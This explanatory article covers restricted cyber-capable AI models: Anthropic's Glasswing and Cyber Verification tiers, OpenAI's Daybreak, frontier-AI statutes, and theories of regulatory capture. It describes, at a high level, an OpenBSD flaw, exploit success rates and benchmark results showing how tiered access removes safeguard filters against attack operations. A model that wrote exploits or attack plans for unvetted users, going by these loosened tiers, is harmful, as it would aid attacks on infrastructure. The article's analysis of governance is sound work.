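# Voluntary access programmes for critical infrastructure and the regulatory capture argument

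## Restricted AI models and the laws that apply to them

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from general release. Instead, it gave access to organisations it chose, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it wanted defenders to repair those flaws before others had a similarly capable tool.

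An access programme is a developer's arrangement for giving selected users a model, or abilities of a model, that it withholds from the public. These programmes are voluntary because no statute requires a developer to run one. Critics object that a company that picks its own partners and vouches for its own safety is doing a regulator's work in its own interest, and that this prevents binding law. They call this regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Defenders reply that a company can act within weeks while a legislature may need years, and that lawmakers can later adopt what companies have worked out. Much of the dispute depends on how much the law already requires, and of whom.

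### Zero-days and dual use

Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that its hacking skill, which Anthropic did not set out to build, emerged from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision.

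A vulnerability is an error in a program that lets an attacker crash the program, read data from it or take control of the machine. An exploit is the code that does this. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developer does not know about, so no repair, or patch, exists. Once the vulnerability is public, it becomes an N-day. It is still dangerous because, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, attackers can use the patch as a guide to the error while many machines have yet to install it.

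The oldest flaw in Anthropic's account had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data over the internet, they number the bytes, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it by sending a start number about 2³¹ away from the true one. This overflowed the arithmetic, so the number counted as both below one limit and above another. The system then deleted the only entry in an internal list and crashed when it tried to attach a new entry to it. The thousand runs that turned up this flaw and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total.

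The ability to find such errors is useful for both defence and attack. Carlini and colleagues began each search with an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", which a hospital's security team or a criminal gang could equally type. Models that become better at repair also become better at attack. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. A developer can seldom tell the purpose from the request alone, so one that wants to help only defenders has reason to look at who is asking.

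Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it breaks. Fuzzers also raised fears that attackers would gain most, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expect language models to become one too eventually, but they argue for a limited release because they think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

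Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published, so outsiders could not examine them, but the company posted cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had them. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's commentary from the months after the launch, cites some independent confirmation from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and was at that time the only model to have completed the whole attack. The danger was therefore more than a publicity claim, but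 these tests do not show whether limiting access to a short list of partners was the right response.

### The operator and the model

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger many people or the economy, such as power, water, banking, hospitals and telecoms. Nearly all of it runs on software, and much of that software is shared. Most of the world's servers run on the Linux kernel, in which Mythos Preview found a chain of flaws leading to full control of the machine. A single error in the kernel can expose a bank and a hospital on the same day, which helps explain why most of Anthropic's launch partners were suppliers of software and equipment, and only one was a bank.

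The law can apply to the operator, meaning the company that runs the grid or the bank, or to the AI model and the company that trained it. Operators usually have a sector regulator, which can inspect their security and penalise them for neglecting it, whatever tools they use. A water regulator can order a water company to repair its systems, but it has no evident power to order Anthropic to supply the model that would find the faults.

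Some AI laws protect the people about whom a system makes decisions, but do not determine who may have a model that can break into computers. Colorado's 2024 act was one example. As National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes it, the act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, and the state has since replaced it with a milder one.

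### What the law requires of the developer

Four laws place duties specifically on developers of frontier models, three in American states and one in the European Union. California's act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and places the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act contains the same figures, and so does the Illinois act, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high impact capabilities". According to CMS, computing power is the main test there too, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate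 a model based on its capabilities.

| Law and its state in December 2026 | What the developer must do | Can a public body block a release? | Can it decide who uses the model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**: the Commission has had power to fine these developers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; document the model; give the Commission access for evaluation | Not through prior approval; it can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | No | CMS; Article 93 of the Act |
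| **California SB 53**: in effect since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | No | No | AGORA |
| **New York RAISE Act**: takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | No | No | New York State Senate |
| **Illinois SB 315**: takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 2028 | Much the same as in New York; undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No | No | Hunton |

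The European position is the strongest of the four and the least certain. Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice, which adds detail to the Act. Signatories must complete a full assessment of systemic risk two weeks before they place a model on the EU market, and may place it there only if they themselves judge the risk acceptable. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay from the month of the launch, objects that neither the Act nor the guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The essay also argues that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview widely. That was fair in April, before European enforcement began, but it now needs qualifying because Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3%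 of worldwide turnover. A request to restrict a model could limit who uses it, but the Act contains no procedure for the Commission to choose the users.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers restricted models. CMS doubted that the EU had any authority over Mythos Preview while Anthropic kept it off the European market, and thought the company could probably rely on the exemption for research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. If CMS is right, a developer that limits access may avoid duties that a public launch would trigger.

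California's act avoids this problem by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, a developer that gives a model to fifty companies so that they can secure their own software must publish the same report as one that releases it to everybody. The report must include any generally applicable restrictions on use, but it need not name the companies or explain why the developer chose them.

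The act's definition of harm fits the Mythos case less well. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack on a power grid in which a gang directs the model step by step does not obviously meet that last condition, although Anthropic cited the danger of attackers with such a tool as the reason for its restrictions. New York's definition is the same.

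The provision with the most bearing on access requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework includes a promise to hold back dangerous models, breaking that promise is unlawful. But the developer writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue, and CMS considers it "hardly a major disincentive".

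New York's act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement holds little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act does not let the state refuse it because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has already opened in an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. An earlier version of the bill would have forbidden a developer to release a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, but the final text has no such ban.

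Illinois adds a requirement that, from 2028, large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they meet their framework duties. They must share the results with the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the Attorney General can enforce the act, through civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor may catch a developer that breaks its own access rules, but the state has no say in which users those rules admit.

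The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Executive Order 14409, which concerns the government's part in access to frontier models, was issued by the president, not passed by Congress. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reports. Its first version would have barred new state duties in those areas, but one of its two sponsors is reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that a business leaders' group wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Just Security proposes a similar power, under which a regulator would test a model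 and could keep it off the market. The regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, so the developer could apparently still decide alone whether to release a model to a few chosen partners.

No law settled who could use the model, so in April 2026 the choice fell to Anthropic. The company discussed the model with US officials but needed nobody's consent to admit one organisation and leave out another. A hospital or water company that was left out had no public body to appeal to. Anthropic may have chosen well, since its partners maintain software on which much of the world depends. But three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, which raises the question of whose interests the choice served.

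## How developers choose who gets access

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it published a list of partners but no general procedure for becoming one, although maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI both had application portals, tiers of access and lists of the evidence they wanted from applicants. The published rules do not show how consistently either company applies them.

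### Project Glasswing

Glasswing partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits for the first phase. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million received. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

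On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely represented. The announcement named none of them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

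Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it reached that number. Since the estimate did not cover every partner, it described the group Anthropic had chosen rather than a requirement for entry. The only condition Anthropic set for all newcomers was that they meet its security requirements. Still, choosing by the number of people at risk favours suppliers over operators, and many of the new partners were suppliers. A regional power company may serve a few million customers, while an attack on a company that makes control software for hundreds of power companies could affect 100 million people.

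Some large operators waited months for access. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic para detectar* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Duke Energy and other American power companies repeatedly asked both the government and Anthropic for the strongest models. Anthropic gave them access towards the end of the summer, more than four months after the launch partners got the model.

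In August the company began letting customers with a Claude Enterprise plan scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without being admitted to Glasswing. The scans run through a product called Claude Security, which gives customers a list of flaws and suggested repairs but does not let them instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this by arguing that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly. If that is right, a developer can spread the benefit of a restricted model widely without vetting each user as closely, although customers still have to buy the plan.

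### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the program had loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less restricted models for vetted security staff. These safeguards are mainly classifiers, automated filters that block requests or answers resembling an attack. The merged programme has three tiers, and each higher tier removes more blocks. The rules below come from *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's help page for applicants.

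Defense Access covers analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, and checking whether suspected flaws are real. An organisation applying for access supplies its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). It must also replace its API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model, at least every seven days. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days and sets no default limit on the number of users.

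Red Team Access adds penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and exploit writing. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must attest to further controls, including background checks on staff and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house testing team must document the company's security programme, name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and show its skill through certificates, public research or a redacted report. A specialist testing firm needs only one strong credential, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to review applications in two weeks but warns that high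 demand is slowing reviews.

Specialized Access is for teams that test power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, with a maximum of 25 users. An applicant must show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain what it cannot do in the Red Team tier. An organisation does not qualify just by running critical infrastructure. Anthropic reviews every new applicant in depth with the US government and sets no target time for the review. But existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without new approval for the models they already used. A company that Anthropic picked in April, before publishing any criteria, therefore has access that a similar company must now justify in detail.

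Anthropic measured the effect of the tiers with CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that test whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards, for 50 trials per set. The results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

| Access | Trials that the safeguards blocked | Trials that succeeded |
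|---|---|---|
| No admission to the programme | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the trial | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model was the same throughout, so the rise from no successes to 34 is due to differences in the safeguards. Nothing was blocked under Red Team Access, so the 16 failures there reflect the limits of the model's ability. The benchmark consists of attack operations, which Defense Access is not supposed to allow, so the 46 blocks in that tier suggest that the filters were mostly working as intended, although they let four operations through. The test does not measure how often the filters interrupt legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic tells approved users to expect some wrongful blocks.

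The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that Anthropic might reject an organisation if its main business lay outside defence or if it mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic also considered the applicant's legal environment, particularly the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. The later version omits these criteria, and a rejected applicant cannot tell whether Anthropic dropped them or only stopped explaining them. It also shortens the target for Defense Access from seven business days to two. From 15 December 2026, Defense users must use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and may no longer use long-lived API keys.

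### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

In February 2026, two months before Glasswing, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that reduced obstacles to security work with its model GPT‑5.3‑Codex for verified individual users. Teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits and used automated monitoring to detect suspicious activity.

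A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI said it would extend its own trusted access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it did not think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This reads as a contrast with Anthropic, which chose its partners. Yet OpenAI limited the first release of GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so at the highest tier the two approaches were closer than OpenAI's wording suggests.

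In May, OpenAI illustrated the difference between its access levels with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT‑5.5 with its ordinary safeguards refused to write an exploit. For a user with Trusted Access, it wrote one and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to attack a live target. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber also prepared the live attack and tested it on a local machine. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the first preview of this model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT‑5.5. OpenAI's higher levels therefore work much like Anthropic's, by removing refusals from a model that already has the skill.

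The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue supports everyday defensive work and is open to individuals and organisations. Daybreak Red, for authorised attack tests and vulnerability research, is open only to approved organisations and includes the specialised model GPT‑5.6 Cyber. Access to the newer GPT‑6 Cyber requires further approval. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, but GPT‑6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for users without Red access. Blue users can therefore be left without reduced safeguards when OpenAI releases stronger models.

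When OpenAI decides on an application, it considers identity, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion seems hard to apply without judgement, and it could favour a security firm with many clients over a hospital that only wants to protect itself. OpenAI does state that a purchase or commercial contract cannot guarantee access.

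Individuals face strict identity checks. They need a paid plan, extra security on their account and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is logging in). Biometric Update reports that the company Persona handles the identity check, which includes a government ID, and that OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. If OpenAI turns an individual down, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant describes passing the Persona check and still receiving a refusal that support could not explain. The same person reports getting into Anthropic's programme at once. We can't tell from one complaint how often this happens, but OpenAI has admitted to a technical error in its verification process.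 It withdrew access from the individual Blue users affected, apologised and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would get back in.

The table compares the procedures. Glasswing appears as it stood before the merger.

| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak Blue and Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who applies** | Open-source maintainers, through a separate scheme; no form for others in the launch announcement | Organisations for any tier; individuals for Defense only | Organisations for either tier; individuals for Blue only |
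| **Evidence** | Compliance with Anthropic's security requirements | Identity, description of work, attested security controls; proof of testing work for Red Team; authority to test high-risk systems for Specialized | Identity or details of the organisation, its security capabilities and intended work; a physical key for individuals |
| **Who decides** | Anthropic | Anthropic, working with the US government on Specialized | OpenAI |
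| **Target time** | None in the announcements | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | None published |
| **Forbidden uses** | None listed in the announcements | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference | Unauthorised testing, malicious use, resale, use in products for customers |
| **Monitoring** | Not described in the announcements | Anthropic keeps data, with some exemptions, and people review automated flags | Automated checks; approval does not exempt a user from data retention |
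| **What ends access** | Not described in the announcements | Violation of Anthropic's policies, at its sole discretion; unapproved service to customers | For individuals, loss of the required plan or account security; other eligibility or policy decisions |
| **Published criteria** | A description of the partners | Detailed lists of evidence, which do not guarantee approval | General factors |
| **Refusals and appeals** | No procedure in the announcements | Applicant may reapply after seven days; no appeal described | Some applicants may retry; support cannot overrule a verification decision |
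| **Source** | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic's current rules are more specific than the other company's, especially for testing firms, which can see in advance which documents Anthropic accepts. Neither company's help pages give the number of applicants it has refused or offer an appeal outside the company. A customer that buys Claude or Daybreak through a cloud provider still needs the developer's approval.

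### Credits and help for infrastructure operators

Permission to use a model does little for an organisation that cannot pay for it or has nobody to run it. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, along with training and technical support, and aimed for the subsidy to be used up within six months. OpenAI said it would start in the United States and prioritise essential services, including water utilities and grid operators, as well as local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It reported that Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by then, including defence and law enforcement bodies, a kind of customer Anthropic had said it was cautious about.

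The subsidy has its own application form. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that filling it in does not guarantee eligibility, money, access to a model or a timetable. OpenAI is also working with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which American state and local bodies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive describes a six-month pilot to train a group of water utilities and other public bodies.

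Anthropic's offers are smaller and more scattered. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. StateScoop reports a further $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with smaller governments able to apply for up to $100,000 each. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $20,000, so $100,000 would pay for at least five searches on that scale. All these sums are credits at prices the developers set, so they are a poor measure of what the companies are giving up.

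On 8 October Anthropic (2026) added the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to those who protect operational technology, the computers that control pumps, switches and other physical equipment. It works largely through suppliers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, says it pairs Anthropic's models and staff with the expertise of cybersecurity companies. Hitachi, a founding partner that makes industrial control systems, says the programme will build Claude into the products of trusted firms that serve infrastructure operators. An operator whose supplier takes part may therefore benefit without applying to Anthropic.

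### Three applicants

Suppose a small American water utility has one IT employee and runs on equipment bought from outside suppliers. At Anthropic, it would apply for Defense Access and could have an answer in two days if its account security is in order. The employee could then use Claude to investigate alerts or check whether a newly announced flaw affects the pumps. Penetration testing falls under the Red Team tier, and the utility has no team to put forward. It would have to hire a testing firm, which would need to be admitted itself and also get separate approval to serve clients, which takes about another week. At OpenAI, the utility would ask for Blue and fill in the form for credits. Water is one of OpenAI's priorities, so the utility's chances may be good, but it wouldn't know when to expect a decision. With either company, it may still have to wait for its suppliers to fix any flaws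 it finds.

An independent researcher who looks for flaws in other people's software can enter only the lowest tier of each programme. Anthropic asks for a paid plan and an identity check, and lets the researcher take part in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI also asks for the physical key. Neither admits individuals to the tier meant for writing exploits or full attack tests, whatever their record, although OpenAI mentions a few exceptions that nobody can apply for. To reach that tier, a researcher would have to join or found a firm. Anthropic would require a new firm without a strong credential of its own to have been registered for a year.

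The third applicant is a grid operator outside the United States with its own team of testers. It can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access and Red Team Access on the same published terms as an American company. To test the grid's control systems without the remaining blocks, it needs Specialized Access, and a foreign government takes part in that review. An operator that joined Glasswing in June would already be in that tier. At OpenAI, the operator must find out whether Daybreak is available in its region, because the help pages do not list the regions. It could then seek Red and, separately, GPT‑6 Cyber. The $1 billion subsidy began with American organisations, and in September OpenAI said only that it intended to extend the model to partner countries in the following weeks. The operator's energy regulator has no vote in either company's procedure, but its rules can help because Anthropic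 accepts a legal security duty as part of the evidence for Red Team Access.

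## What regulatory capture means and how it is detected

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets their strongest models under rules they wrote themselves. Critics call this regulatory capture, but economists and political scientists developed that idea to explain how firms influence rules made by the state. Whether the charge fits depends on how one defines capture and how much evidence one requires.

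### How an industry gains from regulation

The American economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit, contrary to the common view that governments regulate to protect the public. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although writers on capture nearly always cite it.

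Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, barriers to new competitors, measures against rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help with fixing prices. He thought barriers were usually worth more than money because new firms would arrive to share a subsidy. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that amount in cash would have suited the refiners equally well if they had not had to share it with newcomers. Such a policy can survive in a democracy because each refiner gains a lot, while each consumer loses too little to organise against it. Engstrom (2013) describes these unequal stakes as part of the classic account of capture.

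Stigler's main test concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railway journeys were longer and trucks competed less with trains, and where the roads were better. Road quality is a public concern, so his results do not show that private interests decided everything. Texas and Louisiana provide more direct evidence. They limited a truck to a load of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road in either case, so protecting the roads cannot explain the difference.

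Later scholars disagreed about how broadly to define capture. Dal Bó's research review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a broad sense, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The narrow sense fits a water or electricity company with its own regulator but hardly fits an AI developer. The broad sense easily fits developers, but it covers so much ordinary lobbying that it cannot separate harmful influence from legitimate persuasion.

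### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss give a more exact definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. The definition covers both the text of a law and the way officials apply it, but a single favourable decision does not count as capture. They write mainly about regulated industries but accept that a trade union or another interest group could capture a rule too.

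In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. A regulation is worth having if its net benefit is at least some threshold η, which is zero or higher. Capture is weak if B − K − C is still at least η, and strong if it is less than η.

Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of $100 million at a cost of $40 million, and the threshold for net benefit is zero. If industry pressure destroys $20 million of the benefits, the public still gains $40 million, so capture is weak and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If it destroys $70 million, the public loses $10 million and would be better off with no rule or a new one. Because the test is harm to the public rather than officials' motives, even a rule that officials wrote entirely to please an industry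 is only weakly captured if the public still comes out ahead.

Stigler was concerned with industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Corrosive capture, by contrast, makes a rule or its enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. Carpenter and Moss mention two federal banking agencies that declared, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Moss and Carpenter think that pressure to reduce regulation is now probably more common than efforts to expand it. The American judge Richard Posner considers the word "capture" out of date for this reason, because firms now mostly want to weaken regulation and no longer try to use it against competitors. On his narrower usage, the complaint about access programmes would need another word, since critics mainly fear that these programmes keep binding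 law from being adopted.

### Information capture and cultural capture

An industry can influence officials through bribes, campaign donations and the prospect of a well-paid job, but it can also get its way with officials who are honest and want to serve the public.

Regulatory capture can occur through the volume of information an agency receives, which is called information capture. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that Congress and the courts failed to require any filtering of this material, so participants have reason to send too much. Suppose an agency proposes a limit on an industrial solvent, and the manufacturers send 10,000 pages of studies while a residents' group sends 20. The agency's staff must deal with all of it, the residents cannot check the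 studies, and the final rule may follow the manufacturers' data because nobody else has mastered it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture in American AI policy.

Cultural capture works through officials' beliefs. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Citibank had to follow only South Dakota's law on interest, because it had placed its card business there to take advantage of the state's rules. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

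Kwak sees this as part of a long campaign to free banks from state law. In his view, the financial industry seems to have gained the regulators' cooperation partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, summarises the three channels he identifies: regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In 2003 the same agency proposed two more rules to override state law and received over 2,700 letters. Apart from form letters, the vast majority opposed the rules, but the agency kept the core of the rules.

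Kwak recognises that none of this proves capture. The regulator may have thought this was the correct reading of the statute, and there was a plausible argument that uniform rules would make credit cheaper. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them and that data on officials' social ties to lobbyists are hard to find. Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for this difficulty, and count a change in prevailing opinion as capture only if firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit and the public lost by it.

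### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss set three tests for regulatory capture. An investigator must first state what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong. The investigator must then show that policy moved away from that standard and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, the investigator must provide evidence that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss do not expect the certainty of a randomised experiment, which is seldom possible in politics.

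Stating the public interest separately prevents a critic from treating whatever the industry dislikes as the public good. In a piece for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the standard from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This is difficult for access programmes because no statute specifies who should have access to a restricted model. A critic has to propose a standard, such as the greatest reduction in successful attacks on essential services, and defend it against alternatives. Someone who cares more about treating applicants equally might judge the same list of partners differently.

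Requiring evidence of intent and causation goes against Stigler, who thought researchers should deduce a policy's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. An industry may gain by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a side effect of a rule that serves everyone.

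A decision by the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 shows how this inference can go wrong. The commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from competition, and scholars came to regard this as a classic case of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record and found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of reception.

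A revealing document can also mislead investigators about whether capture occurred. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. He wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal", that the commission satisfied the public's demand for control, and that it could protect the railways from hostile legislation. Generations of writers have cited the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records one interested observer's prediction and provides no direct evidence of how the commission behaved. Similarly, a memo from an AI company that recommended an access programme as protection against legislation would be good evidence of intent, but an investigator would still have to show that the programme had provided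 that protection.

Few cases meet the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and, by Stigler's account, had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they find it hard to prove that the industry brought this about. They accept that such a strict standard may cause scholars to miss some real capture, but they consider false diagnoses far more common. Legislators often have to decide before such evidence exists, and a company's influence may still be harmful even if current evidence doesn't show that it has captured its regulator.

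### Self-regulation, delegation and displacement

Self-regulation means that an industry or firm sets and enforces its own rules. It can do this without influencing any official, whereas regulatory capture requires it to shape a public rule in its favour or prevent one from being made. In a mixed form called enforced self-regulation, a firm writes the rules, but a public authority approves them and can punish breaches.

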